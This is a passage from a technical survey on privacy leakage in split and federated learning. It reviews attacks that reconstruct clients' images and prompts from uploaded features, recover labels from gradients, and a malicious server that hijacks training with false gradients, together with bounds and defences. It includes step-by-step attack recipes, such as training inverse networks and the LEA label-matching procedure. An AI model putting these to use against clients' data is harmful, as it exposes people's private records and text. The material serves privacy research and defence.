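An observer who has a copy of the client's layers can search for the input. They start from a random picture, run it through the layers and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its features match the uploaded ones. Quite different pictures can have similar features, so it helps to favour pictures that look natural. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, to judge how natural a picture looks.

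Training an inverse network takes more preparation, but each reconstruction is then fast:

1. Collect pictures similar to the client's.
2. Run them through the client's layers to get their features.
3. Train a network to turn the features back into the pictures.
4. Feed it the client's uploads.

To reconstruct a picture from its features, the observer needs similar pictures and either a copy of the client's layers or a way to get features for known pictures. In the one-upload protocol, the server already has the copy because it sent out the frozen layers. *ResSFL* (2022) reports an inversion error of only 0.005 for an undefended VGG-11 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. *What Your Features Reveal* (2026) describes an attack that needs only a few pairs of pictures and features and no access to the parameters. It produced faithful reconstructions from networks as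 different as AlexNet, an early image classifier, and YOLO11, a recent object detector.

During split training, the server has no copy of the client's part of the model, because its parameters change with every batch. The features alone may not be enough to recover the input. If the client's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, a rotated input and a W rotated to compensate give the same features. Knowing what real pictures look like helps identify the correct input, since mixing a photograph's pixels in this way rarely gives another plausible photograph.

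*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) describes an attack called SDAR, in which the server trains a substitute for the client's layers on similar pictures of its own. The server also trains a discriminator to distinguish the substitute's features from the client's, and trains the substitute to produce features that the discriminator mistakes for the client's. It then trains a decoder to reconstruct pictures from the substitute's features and applies it to the client's features. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-20 network cut at the deep split level 7, the reconstruction error was below 0.025 in both plain and U-shaped split learning. An earlier passive attack, PCAT, performed poorly at levels 6 and 7. SDAR improves as training goes on, because the server collects more client features for the substitute to imitate.

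A malicious server can instead make the client's layers imitate its own. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) introduced this feature-space hijacking attack. The server first trains a pilot network to turn public pictures similar to the client's into features, and an inverse network to turn those features back into pictures. A discriminator learns to tell the pilot's features from the client's. The server then replaces the honest gradient with one that pushes the client's features towards the pilot's, until the inverse network can also turn the client's uploaded features back into pictures.

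The attack works without the server knowing the client's parameters, but only if the client keeps training on whatever gradients the server returns. U-shaped split learning doesn't prevent it, because the server can send made-up inputs to the client's final layers and ignore the gradients it gets back. The attack also applies to split federated learning. However, the false gradients stop the shared model from learning its task, so clients may notice. SDAR achieved comparable results without tampering, so a server that has pictures similar to the clients' may gain little by risking detection.

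### Is a deeper split safer?

Leakage cannot increase from one layer to the next, but how much it helps to leave more layers with the client depends on the architecture. In *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked several vision networks at different depths, using inverse networks. For CIFAR-10, they used two thirds of the images to train the network under attack and one sixth to train the inverse network, and tested on the rest.

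| Network and cut | Numbers uploaded per picture | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, before layer 26 | 65,536 or more | below 0.02 |
| VGG19, layer 30 | 32,768 | 0.066 |
| VGG19, layer 39 | 32,768 | 0.137 |
| IR-152, block 40 | 16,384 | 0.018 |
| IR-152, block 50 | 8,192 | 0.057 |

Reconstructions with an error below 0.02 generally looked good. In VGG19, a plain chain of layers, features become hard to invert about halfway through. The error doubles between layers 30 and 39 although the upload size stays the same, so size alone cannot explain the increase.

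IR-152 is a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, so details can pass through many blocks almost unchanged. The reconstruction error stays below 0.02 up to block 48, then jumps at block 49, near the end of the network. Within some ranges, deeper cuts gave slightly better reconstructions. Deeper features contain no more information about the picture than earlier ones, but they may be easier to reconstruct from with a particular inverse network.

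The vision transformer, which keeps a separate list of numbers for each of 256 patches of the picture, did not become safe at any depth. An attack on the sixth and last layer of a small one still reconstructed the picture accurately.

Liu and colleagues explain the jumps by a change in what the features represent. Early features describe the individual picture. In the later layers of a classifier, the features of pictures in the same class bunch together, so the upload shows the class and little else. They derive a bound of the form

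H(x|z) ≥ H(x) − (D/2) log₂(2πe R²/D) − H(y) − correction.

Here D is the number of features, y is the label, and R² is the average squared distance between a picture's features and the mean for its class, measured in the class where the features are most spread out. The correction depends on the precision of the features. The more tightly features cluster around their class means, the more uncertainty about the picture remains.

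The bound probably guarantees nothing in practice. A CIFAR-10 picture contains at most 24,576 bits, and enlarging it to 64 × 64 pixels, as in these experiments, adds none. With D = 8192, the bound can be above zero only if it allows fewer than 3 bits per feature on average, and computers normally store features with far more precision. R² also shrinks if the client scales its features down, even though scaling hides nothing. The bound is more useful as a guide to where attacks may start to fail, and it is easy to calculate because an analyst can use class means and distances without estimating mutual information.

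The attack at block 50 may also understate the leakage. The inverse network's error there was 0.021 on its training pictures and 0.057 on new ones. It had partly memorised its training set of roughly 10,000 pictures, and a larger set might have helped. A stronger inverse network with enriched features reduced the error on new pictures by 14% at block 50 and by 35% at block 40. This suggests that block 50 is harder to attack, but it doesn't show that the features there contain too little information to reconstruct the picture.

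A safer cut may be impractical, depending on the network. It requires the client to hold 2.5% of the parameters in VGG-style networks, but more than 78% in ResNet-style networks. These results come from networks trained on the classes in the clients' data. The frozen layers in the one-upload protocol were trained to separate ImageNet's classes, so they may cluster the clients' images less tightly.

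### Width, training and data

In tests on small image networks, Deng and colleagues found that widening ResNet-18, which gives it more features per layer, raised both the quality of reconstructions and FSInfo, their Fisher-based leakage measure. Extra depth had a less consistent effect, and ResNet-34 did not always leak less than ResNet-18. In VGG-9, FSInfo fell between the fifth and sixth split points but could rise between the third and fourth. The true leakage cannot have risen there, but FSInfo can rise because its formula adds the same assumed noise to every layer's output, and that noise matters less when a layer scales its output up.

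Deng and colleagues also tracked FSInfo while training VGG-5 and VGG-9, and found that it started high, fell, and then rose again. They suggest that an untrained network reacts strongly to its input, and that a network trained for too long begins to memorise details. However, they measured overfitting by the number of passes through the data, and they plotted FSInfo rather than the success of attacks. Growing feature values could produce some of the late rise. The analysis of bunching implies that inputs should instead become harder to recover, since classes tend to draw closer together as training continues. It is therefore unclear whether overfitting makes inputs easier to recover.

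Simple pictures are easier to reconstruct. With VGG-5, FSInfo was higher for MNIST (handwritten digits) than for CIFAR-10 at all four split points. Liu and colleagues found that VGG19 features of KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) remained easy to invert until about layer 43, much later than for CIFAR-10.

But a low error on such pictures can be misleading. Hwang and colleagues point out that an attacker can score fairly well on MNIST by drawing white, number-like squiggles on a black background, so they compare their error bound with the value it would have if the upload revealed nothing.

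Reconstruction quality also depends on the attacker's own data. Liu and colleagues attacked the KMNIST network with inverse networks trained on other KMNIST characters, on MNIST digits, or on EMNIST, a larger set that includes letters. KMNIST worked best. MNIST worked better than EMNIST when the sets were the same size, but EMNIST's extra samples helped. All three gave accurate reconstructions at shallow cuts. At deeper cuts, the network trained on MNIST tended to produce shapes like a 0, and the one trained on EMNIST produced shapes like a D. Such reconstructions may look convincing, but they come mostly from the attacker's training data.

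In an earlier paper, *How Breakable Is Privacy*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the factors into one criterion for how hard inversion is. The criterion uses the mutual information between input and features, the remaining uncertainty about the input, the entropy of the features, and the average number of non-zero features. In a network without noise, the mutual information equals the entropy of the features. For a given set of pictures, it also determines the remaining uncertainty, so the first three factors amount to one. The number of non-zero features adds practical information, because an observer who sees a zero from a ReLU learns only that a weighted sum was not positive. The paper tests the criterion with MINE, so the test has that estimator's weaknesses.

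### Recovering prompts from language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries for Llama 2). The client converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, runs the first few transformer layers and uploads the result. An attacker can recover a token exactly from an approximate reconstruction, as long as it is close enough to identify the right token.

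In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, Yao and Li concluded that split learning usually protects text. They tested UnSplit, an attack that needs no data similar to the client's. It alternately adjusts a guess of the input and a guess of the client's parameters until the resulting output matches what the client uploaded. They adapted it to text by starting from the model's public parameters and matching each recovered embedding to the nearest one in the vocabulary. The table shows the share of tokens UnSplit recovered from Wikipedia articles when the client held one transformer layer.

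| Model | First training step | Second training step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 0.4% |
| OPT | 43.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 | 36.1% | 0.9% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.7% | 1.2% |

The server knows the client's parameters exactly at the first step, because training has not changed them yet. Even then, the attack failed on GPT-2 when the client held four layers. Yao and Li therefore describe GPT-2 with one client layer at the first step as a special case, which clients can avoid by using public text for that step.

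The fall at the second step probably reflects a weakness of UnSplit rather than a fall in leakage. Yao and Li used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the first update changes each parameter by only about five millionths and the features should hardly change. The main obstacle seems to have been dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. When they switched it off, UnSplit recovered more than 80% of the tokens from GPT-2 and more than 50% from OPT at the second step. Dropout made little difference at the first step, so it seems to make the parameters harder to guess more than it hides the text.

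A reconstruction with a low accuracy score can also expose private text. Yao and Li's sample reconstruction at 11.69% accuracy comes from an article about a warship, and its opening correctly names the ship, its guns and one of its radar sets, even though they treat an accuracy of around 10% as a failure. The accuracy was the same for GPT-2 at the second step when they trained it with LoRA, a common method that trains only small added matrices. With ordinary fine-tuning on a collection of company emails, the accuracy for GPT-2 was 23.8%.

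They excluded inverse networks because, they argued, the server has no text like the client's. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) tests such attacks on Llama-2 and Mistral models that are split for answering prompts rather than for training, so the client's layers stay fixed. A classifier with about 181 million parameters learns to predict each token from the features at its position. With four layers on the client and no defence, classifiers of this kind recovered 86% to 97% of the tokens in clinical notes, legal cases and airline reviews. A search for matching embeddings did almost as well.

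Splitting the model at a deeper layer barely reduced recovery. On the medical text, the attack recovered 84.7% of tokens after 4 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, 80.7% after 8, 80.2% after 12 and 81.1% after 16. Results were similar for vision transformers, which also keep separate features for each part of the input. The attacks also recovered less common words. With a mild defence in place, they still found 85% to 89% of the tokens outside the 118 most frequent words and punctuation marks.

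Fano's inequality converts these scores into bits. If an attacker picks the right token out of 32,000 85% of the time, an average of at most 2.9 bits of uncertainty remain per token, compared with 15 bits if every token were equally likely. At 97% accuracy, at most 0.6 bits remain. Ordinary text is partly predictable even without the upload, so the upload accounts for less than the full difference.

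Training gives the server gradients as well as features. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses the gradient to find candidate tokens and the features to choose between them. It also discusses BiSR, which guesses the text with an inverse network and then refines the guess until it matches both the features and the gradients. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) found that the model's answers are at risk too. The failure of UnSplit is not good evidence that prompts are safe, because public text is plentiful and most clients start from public models.

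### Do attacks and bit measures agree?

Attacks and bit measures agree best when ranking the layers of a small image network by leakage, where FSInfo correlates closely with the attack's error. They agree less on how much information leaks. For ResNet-18, SSIM rises more steeply once FSInfo reaches about 0.5, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have missed some of the available information. In *How Breakable Is Privacy*, a new defence at least halved the measured mutual information compared with the best earlier defence, but raised the reconstruction error by only about 30%.

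Error bounds are easier to compare with attacks because both use the same units. The earlier bound from Maeng and colleagues adds up the Fisher information over all directions of the input and then inverts the total. If F is the Fisher information of the upload, S that of the data distribution and d the number of input values, the squared error per value is at least

d / (Tr E[F] + Tr S),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Hwang and colleagues invert first and add afterwards:

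error ≥ (1/d) Tr[(E[F] + S)⁻¹].

The order matters when an upload reveals some directions and hides others. For example, if two independent inputs each follow a standard normal distribution, S is the identity matrix. If F is 99 for the first input and 0 for the second, the attacker can recover the first with an error of 0.01 but can only guess the second, with an error of 1. The average error is 0.505, which is exactly what the new bound gives. The old bound gives 2/101, or about 0.02.

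The old bound also drops to zero when the client adds no noise. Another version of the new bound remains useful in that case if the client's layers discard the same directions for every input. If only r of the d directions reach the upload and the input values are independent standard normals, the error is at least 1 − r/d. For example, if 1024 of 3072 directions reach the upload, the error is at least two thirds. The bound is smaller for real pictures, because the attacker can often guess the missing directions from the others.

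Hwang and colleagues tested the bounds against searches and inverse networks. For normally distributed inputs and a client that applies only a linear transformation, the error of the best possible attack matched the bound exactly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack achieved an error below the bound. The bound was fairly close to the attacks' errors for linear clients and early cuts, but often well below them for trained networks with middle or late cuts. This may be because the bound misses some of the difficulty that depth adds, or because the attacks were too weak for deep features. In the linear tests, searches worked better than inverse networks when the upload contained more numbers than the input, and worse when it contained fewer.

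For uploads without noise, Hwang and colleagues also use a judgement-based cutoff. They treat a direction as lost if the features' squared sensitivity to it is below one ten-thousandth of the maximum. This tightens the bound, but the bound is no longer a strict guarantee, because an observer with exact features could amplify the weak directions.

When attacks fail and the bounds are low, the leakage remains unknown. For example, Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained a client to disguise its features by adding a learned adjustment, while an attacker trained alongside it. That attacker's accuracy fell to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85% of tokens from the same features. The adjustment was reversible, so it had not changed the mutual information between the input and the features.

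The paper's own guarantee applies Fano's inequality to whole prompts, which works if all prompts are equally likely. But if the observer already knows the prompt, the guess is always right even though the leakage is zero.

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, count a failed attack as evidence of privacy only if the same attack has detected a known leak under comparable conditions. They reviewed a series of experiments in which only 4 of 24 required tests had passed such checks. Those four still found leaks in 13 of the 19 configurations. In another experiment, a programming error paired each token's features with the following token. The test therefore measured how well the features predicted the next token, which made the client seem to resist reconstruction.

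Estimates of mutual information can miss leakage entirely. Politis and Pappas consider a client that uploads its raw input, which is equally likely to be any of 256 values. The upload leaks all 8 bits, but an estimator like MINE returns zero if its scoring network gives every pair of input and upload the same score.

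## How do labels leak, and how much can they reveal?

An observer who reconstructs a picture can usually see what it shows, but there are also ways to learn its class without reconstructing anything. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that tells photos of dogs from photos of cats. The fact that a photo shows a dog is label information. The colour of the fur and the furniture in the background are other information about the input. For a label Y, an input X and an upload Z, the total leakage divides in the same way:

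I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first term is label leakage. The second is what somebody who already knows the label can still learn from the upload.

A label has only a few possible values, and the observer normally knows what each one means. Wang and colleagues note that it is much harder to define what an observer knows in advance about features or gradients. The label may also be what a client wants to hide. Khan and Michalas give the example of a medical network with the labels "cancer detected" and "no cancer", where anyone who learns the label learns the patient's condition without seeing any records. In a shop's data, the label may be whether a customer bought a particular product.

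Label leakage cannot exceed the label's entropy H(Y), which is at most log₂ c for c classes. With ten balanced classes, the limit is 3.32 bits per label, or 26.6 bits for a client with k = 8 samples. Even a fully exposed label would add very little to a leakage total for the whole input.

The ceiling is an average over samples, so one upload can reveal more than this about a patient, who may be among those most harmed by disclosure. In the clinic where 91% of patients share one diagnosis, the ceiling is 0.72 bits, but an upload that reveals a diagnosis affecting 1% of patients gives the observer log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits about that patient.

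### Labels sent openly or counted from gradients

In plain split learning, split federated learning and the one-upload protocol, clients send their labels to the server in readable form, so the server learns all of them without an attack.

Clients in ordinary federated learning send no labels, but the gradient of the last layer depends on them in a simple way. Suppose the layer before it outputs a list of numbers h, none of them negative, as with ReLU. For one sample, the gradient for the weights leading to class i is

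(pᵢ − yᵢ) h,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient is therefore negative only for the true class. The client uploads the average over its k samples, and a negative average for class i proves that at least one sample belongs to that class. A positive average proves nothing, because samples from other classes may outweigh the negative ones.

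The size of the gradient also shows how many samples a class has. This is easiest to see in the last layer's biases, which are constants added to each class's score. The gradient for the bias of class i is the average of pᵢ − yᵢ. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. If three of a client's eight pictures show dogs, the gradient for the dog class is about 0.1 − 3/8 = −0.275, from which the server can recover the count of three. The server learns how many samples fall in each class, but not which sample has which label. If the client is one patient's phone, a count of one for a disease is enough to reveal that patient's diagnosis.

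*User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that uses the sign and size of these gradients. Earlier methods of this kind worked only for single samples or for two classes. The paper tests its attack on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and CelebA (celebrity faces). When clients took one gradient step per round, an attacker with data similar to the clients' recovered the labels with more than 98% accuracy early in training. Such data help because the attacker can run them through the current model to estimate pᵢ.

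The attack was less effective on untrained models when clients took several steps before uploading, though it still exposed labels. It also weakened as the model learned, since pᵢ moves towards yᵢ and the gradients shrink, but even well-trained models leaked some label information. *Harmful Bias* describes a later attack that uses the bias gradients and makes fewer assumptions about the network. The bias gradient does not contain h, so its sign has the same meaning whether or not h is negative.

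### Gradients returned to clients

In vertical federated learning, labels can leak to the clients that don't hold them, because the label holder sends those clients gradients. If the label holder only adds the clients' outputs and turns the sums into probabilities, a sample's gradient has one entry per class, pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i and yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the model gives ten classes equal probability, nine entries are 0.1 and the entry for the true class is −0.9.

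Gradients are harder to read when the label holder adds its own layers, but *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-Party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents two simple ways to recover the labels accurately in problems with two classes. The first uses the size of the gradient. Suppose 5% of customers buy a product and the model gives every customer a 5% chance of buying. The factor p − y is −0.95 for a buyer and 0.05 for everyone else, so buyers' gradients tend to be about 19 times larger. The second uses the gradient's direction. The factor has opposite signs for the two classes, so their gradients tend to point in opposite directions.

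Both methods need a separate gradient for each sample. Averaging over a batch may not help, as Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, proved for logistic regression, a model with a single layer that predicts one of two classes. They studied systems that simplify the gradient so that it can be computed under encryption. For a batch of s samples, a client then obtains

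(1/4s) Σ fᵢxᵢ, with fᵢ = θ·xᵢ − 2yᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the client's own data about person i, yᵢ is now 1 or −1, and θ·xᵢ is the model's score for that person, computed from every party's attributes. The client knows every xᵢ. If it holds at least s attributes, it has at least as many equations as unknowns and can solve for each fᵢ. As long as each score is between −2 and 2, fᵢ has the opposite sign to yᵢ, so the client can recover every label in the batch.

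Scores are normally small at the start of training. If the parameters start at zero, the input vectors have length at most 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, Hu and colleagues' bound guarantees that the attack works for at least the first 28 steps. That is enough to get every label if the data fit into 28 batches. The number of clients makes no difference, because the attack depends only on the total score. A malicious client can also raise the limit on batch size about 31-fold, with typical encryption settings, by adding invented columns to its data and packing the extra results into the encrypted messages.

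Gradient attacks on deeper networks are less reliable. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) tested an attack that sorts the returned gradients into one group per class. Its accuracy was very low, sometimes below chance, even on MNIST with a single client supplying the features. Inferring labels from the gradients' signs still worked when the attacker could see gradients linked directly to the predictions. A label holder can also disguise the gradients, as in *LADSG* (2025), which reports reducing the success of attacks by up to 60% while lowering accuracy by less than 5%.

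### Where label information sits in the network

Another group of attacks uses the client's own features. As the client trains on the returned gradients, its features for samples of the same class may become similar. In a clustering attack, the client sorts its features into groups and treats each group as a class. In a model completion attack, it obtains a few labelled samples, adds a small final layer to its part of the network, and trains the result to predict labels.

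Liu and colleagues question how much the clients' layers learn about labels. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, CINIC-10 (a larger set of small pictures in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They divided each picture's columns among up to 16 clients and gave the label holder only the labels. They then estimated the mutual information between the labels and each layer's output. The highest value in the label holder's layers was 13 to 307 times the highest value in the clients' layers. The estimate for each client's upload fell as the number of clients grew. They conclude that the clients' layers mostly extract features, while the label holder's layers connect those features to labels and compensate when the clients' layers do less.

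They also give a proof that label information must increase with depth, but it questionably assumes that the label is produced at the end of the network and depends on the input only through the layers. That describes the network's prediction, whereas the true label exists before the network processes the picture. The data processing inequality therefore applies in the opposite direction, and no layer can contain more information about the label than its own input does. The measured increase must come from the estimator, which detects label information more easily once the network has separated the classes.

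The exception is the point that receives several clients' uploads, since together they can contain more information about the label than any one of them. The fall in each client's share is also plausible, because a client with a sixteenth of the columns has less information. This fall occurs when a fixed set of attributes is divided among more clients. If a new client brings new attributes instead, the others keep all the attributes they had.

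Liu and colleagues tested whether attacks depend on a natural match between pictures and labels by giving the same pictures new labels. For CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into five, such as pets and ungulates. For MNIST, one new task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The label holder's predictions stayed about as accurate, but the reported attack accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.9% to 18.7% for model completion and from 85.5% to 17.0% for clustering. Liu and colleagues call the attacks' earlier success largely an illusion.

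The fall on MNIST comes mostly from the scoring. To allow for easier guessing with fewer classes, the scoring method divides each accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiplies it by that of the original task. For odd and even digits, this means dividing by 50% and multiplying by 10%, so even a perfect attack would score only 20%. The score of 18.7% corresponds to an actual accuracy of about 93%, almost the same as before. The attacker did learn less, since whether a digit is odd or even is only one bit, but it learned most of that bit. On SVHN, the clustering attack did fall to chance, scoring 9.6% where chance is 10%.

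Liu and colleagues propose a defence that moves the cut layer towards the input, so the client runs fewer layers and the label holder runs more. The table shows both attacks' accuracy before and after moving the cut by three layers, with one client supplying the features.

| Data | Clustering, before | Clustering, after | Model completion, before | Model completion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
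| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| SVHN | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| GTSRB | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The main model lost almost no accuracy and sometimes gained up to 1.5 points. However, only the clustering attack on CINIC-10 came close to chance, and an attacker with some labelled samples still did far better than guessing on every dataset. The defence also shifts risk to the client. Features from early layers are the easiest to turn back into pictures, so a cut that hides labels from the client exposes the client's inputs to the label holder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against moving the cut too far.

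### Naming the clusters

A clustering attack leaves the client with groups but no names for them. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, show how a client can find the names without any labelled samples, by trying the possibilities and comparing each with the gradient it receives in normal training:

1. Sort your own data into c clusters.
2. List every way of assigning the c class names to the clusters.
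3. For each assignment, make a copy of your starting model, train it for one round on the assumed labels, and record the gradient.
4. Pick the assignment whose gradient points in the direction most similar to the real one.
5. Finish training that copy and use it to predict labels.

The comparison has to use the first round because networks trained on the same data can end up with quite different parameters. In one test on breast cancer records, the final parameters had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with those of the wrong assignment and only 0.71 with those of the right one. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The first-round gradients had a similarity of 0.97 for the right assignment and −0.72 for the wrong one.

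There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten classes to ten clusters, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that trying them all would take about three years on their desktop computer. A faster version assigns classes to two clusters at a time. It tries 10 × 9 pairs of classes for the first two clusters, 8 × 7 for the next two, and so on, for a total of 190 models, which took 82 minutes.

| Data | Attacker's share of the attributes | Clustering accuracy | Attack accuracy |
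|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, two participants | 28 of 30 | 93.2% | 92.9–95.6% |
| Breast cancer, four participants | 6 of 30 | 93.2% | 91.5–94.7% |
| Credit records | 5 of 10 | 93.5% | 81.2–94.0% |
| MNIST, three digits | 18 of 28 rows | 93.0% | 96.3–98.3% |
| MNIST, five digits | 18 of 28 rows | 91.2% | 88.9–96.3% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 18 of 28 rows | 88.7% | 82.8–94.0% |

The ranges cover different models and two kinds of label holder, one that only adds up the outputs and one that trains its own layers. The attack did almost as well with four participants as with two, because six of the thirty medical attributes were enough to form good clusters. Even with three attributes, its accuracy was 91.2%. With a single attribute from the credit records, clustering failed and accuracy was only 50.8%.

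Some of these results are less impressive than they look. The credit records contain ten times as many people in one class as in the other, so an attacker who always guesses the larger class is right about 91% of the time. In the digit experiments, the client could identify the labels by looking at its own pictures. Jiang and colleagues report an improvement of 50% to 90% over the best earlier attack without auxiliary data, but that attack was model completion, which can only guess without labelled samples. When the label holder has its own layers, the method also requires their initial weights to be positive, whereas common initialization schemes produce both positive and negative weights. The breast cancer results are the best evidence that the attack could work on real records.

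The attack needs little information from the label holder. The client forms the clusters from its own data, so it needs the gradient only to work out which of the 10! ways to match labels to clusters is correct, which takes log₂ 3,628,800 = 21.8 bits. That averages less than 0.0004 bits per label over the 60,000 training digits. A tiny average leak per label can therefore expose nearly all the labels if the client can already sort the samples into classes using its own data.

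Adding noise to the gradients or compressing them did not reliably stop the attack. Jiang and colleagues propose that the label holder secretly swap the class names before training and translate the predictions back. The attacker then recovers only the swapped names and guesses the true labels no better than chance. This defence fails if the attacker has labelled samples, and in a two-class problem one such sample is enough. It also fails if the classes have very different sizes, as in the credit records, because the attacker can tell the clusters apart by size.

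### Usefulness sets a floor

Accuracy on the intended task is better evidence than a failed attack of how much label information the features contain. If a server can predict labels from the features, the features must contain information about the labels, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on how much.

In the one-upload protocol on CIFAR-10, the server's layers predict the class from a picture's features with 86.51% accuracy, so the error rate e is 0.1349. The steps below calculate the most uncertainty that can remain about the true label Y for someone who knows only the prediction Ŷ.

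1. Before seeing the features, the uncertainty is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.
2. To find Y from Ŷ, first ask whether the prediction is right. The uncertainty about this is at most −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), which is 0.57 bits.
3. If the prediction is right, Y is the same as Ŷ and no uncertainty remains.
4. If it is wrong, Y is one of the other nine classes, which leaves at most log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. This happens 13.49% of the time, so it adds at most 0.43 bits on average.
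5. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 0.57 + 0.43 = 1.00 bits, and the prediction contains at least 3.32 − 1.00 = 2.32 bits about the label.
6. The server computes the prediction from the features, so by the data processing inequality the features contain at least as much.

For c balanced classes, the general formula is

I(Y;Z) ≥ log₂ c + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) − e log₂(c − 1).

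With ten classes, it gives these values:

| Accuracy | Least label leakage per sample |
|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.74 bits |
| 70% | 1.49 bits |
| 86.51% | 2.32 bits |
| 95% | 2.88 bits |
| 99% | 3.21 bits |

The floor is easy to measure reliably, unlike most estimates of mutual information. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points for the accuracy and about 0.02 bits for the floor. The result applies to clients' pictures if they resemble the test pictures. Because the floor is only a minimum, a better classifier might raise it, and a low floor from a poor classifier does not mean that the features contain little information.

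Features that help predict a label must therefore leak information about it. If label leakage is limited to 1 bit per sample, no classifier that uses the features can be more than about 58% accurate on ten balanced classes. With a limit of 0.1 bits, the maximum is about 23%. These accuracy limits hold for any network, noise or compression. When Wang and colleagues rounded each feature from 32 bits to two, the payload shrank to a sixteenth, but accuracy fell only to 85.50%, so the minimum label leakage barely changed, from 2.32 to 2.27 bits. When they also kept only about four of the 4096 features, accuracy was 65% and the minimum leakage was still 1.3 bits.

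A designer can still promise to hide other information, because the floor on leakage applies only to the label that the features are meant to predict. Features that separate dogs from cats could in principle reveal nothing about the furniture, or about a sensitive attribute such as the owner's age, provided that attribute is unrelated to the label.

### When the floor matters

The floor is a practical threat when the observer knows, or can learn, which pattern of features belongs to which class. The server in the one-upload protocol can learn this easily because it trains the classifier on openly labelled uploads. The floor adds no leakage for those samples, since the server already has their labels. But if a client later sends features without a label, the server can run the same classifier and get the class right about 86.5% of the time. Withholding the labels from the start would not help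 much, because the server distributed the frozen layers and can run public pictures with known labels through them, then train a classifier on the resulting features.

An observer who does not know which class each pattern represents may learn nothing about the label from one upload. Suppose the label holder has shuffled the ten class names at random and kept the mapping M secret. Without M, each name is equally likely for any cluster, so I(Y;Z) is zero. For an observer who knows M, I(Y;Z|M) can still be 2.32 bits or more.

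If the clusters are perfect, however, not knowing M leaves only 21.8 bits of uncertainty about the labels of the whole dataset, regardless of how many samples it contains. One labelled sample from each of nine classes removes all of that uncertainty.

The results of moving the cut layer show that features can contain much more label information than a particular attack recovers. On CINIC-10, with one client supplying all the features, the label holder still predicted the class with about 75% accuracy after the move, so the client's features contained at least 1.7 bits about each label. The clustering attack was 13.8% accurate, which on its own implies only that the features contained at least 0.01 bits. Moving the cut made the label information harder for the client to extract but did not remove it, and a client who obtained more labelled samples could recover more.

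When a prediction uses several clients' features, the floor applies to their combined uploads. For example, if the label is whether Ana's random bit equals Ben's, only the two uploads together reveal it. In vertical federated learning, an observer who can read only one client's features may therefore learn much less than the floor suggests, but the floor always applies to the label holder, who receives every client's features.

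The floor measures how much information features contain about a sample's label, so it also does not depend on which client sent them. An observer who infers a diagnosis from an unnamed upload learns something about a particular client only by working out who sent it.

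## What happens to leakage when many clients' uploads are shuffled?

A shuffler removes clients' names from their uploads, so an observer knows that a client's upload is one of the n uploads but not which one. How well this hides the client's data depends on how much of the shuffled list the observer sees and how closely the other uploads resemble that client's.

### One record from the pool

In the simplest case, the observer sees a single record. Nguyen, Wu and Chang (2024), in *Federated Learning for distribution skewed data using sample weights*, imagine drawing one record at random from all the clients' pooled data. They ask how much it reveals about a record X held by one particular client, say Ana. Let W be the drawn record, Θ the client it came from, and s Ana's share of the pool. If the clients' records are independent, then

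I(X;W) ≤ I(X;W,Θ) = s · H(X).

The first step holds because telling the observer whose record it is cannot reduce what they learn. An observer who knows this learns X completely if the record is Ana's, which has probability s, and learns nothing about X otherwise. When n clients hold equal amounts of data, s is 1/n, so the upper bound on leakage is inversely proportional to the number of clients. With 100 such clients, a ten-class label leaks at most 0.033 bits.

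This bound holds even if the observer is told which client the record came from, so it does not depend on anonymity. The leakage about any one client is small only because the record probably came from another. If the observer is not told the client's name, the leakage is much smaller, about (c − 1)/(2n²) nats for c balanced classes, or 0.0006 bits in this example.

Nguyen and colleagues use the bound to argue that their method leaks little when n is large. In that method, clients jointly train an extra model that estimates the distribution of everyone's data. But a server that receives updates to this model gets far more information than one random record contains, and in the one-upload protocol the server receives every record.

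### Label batches
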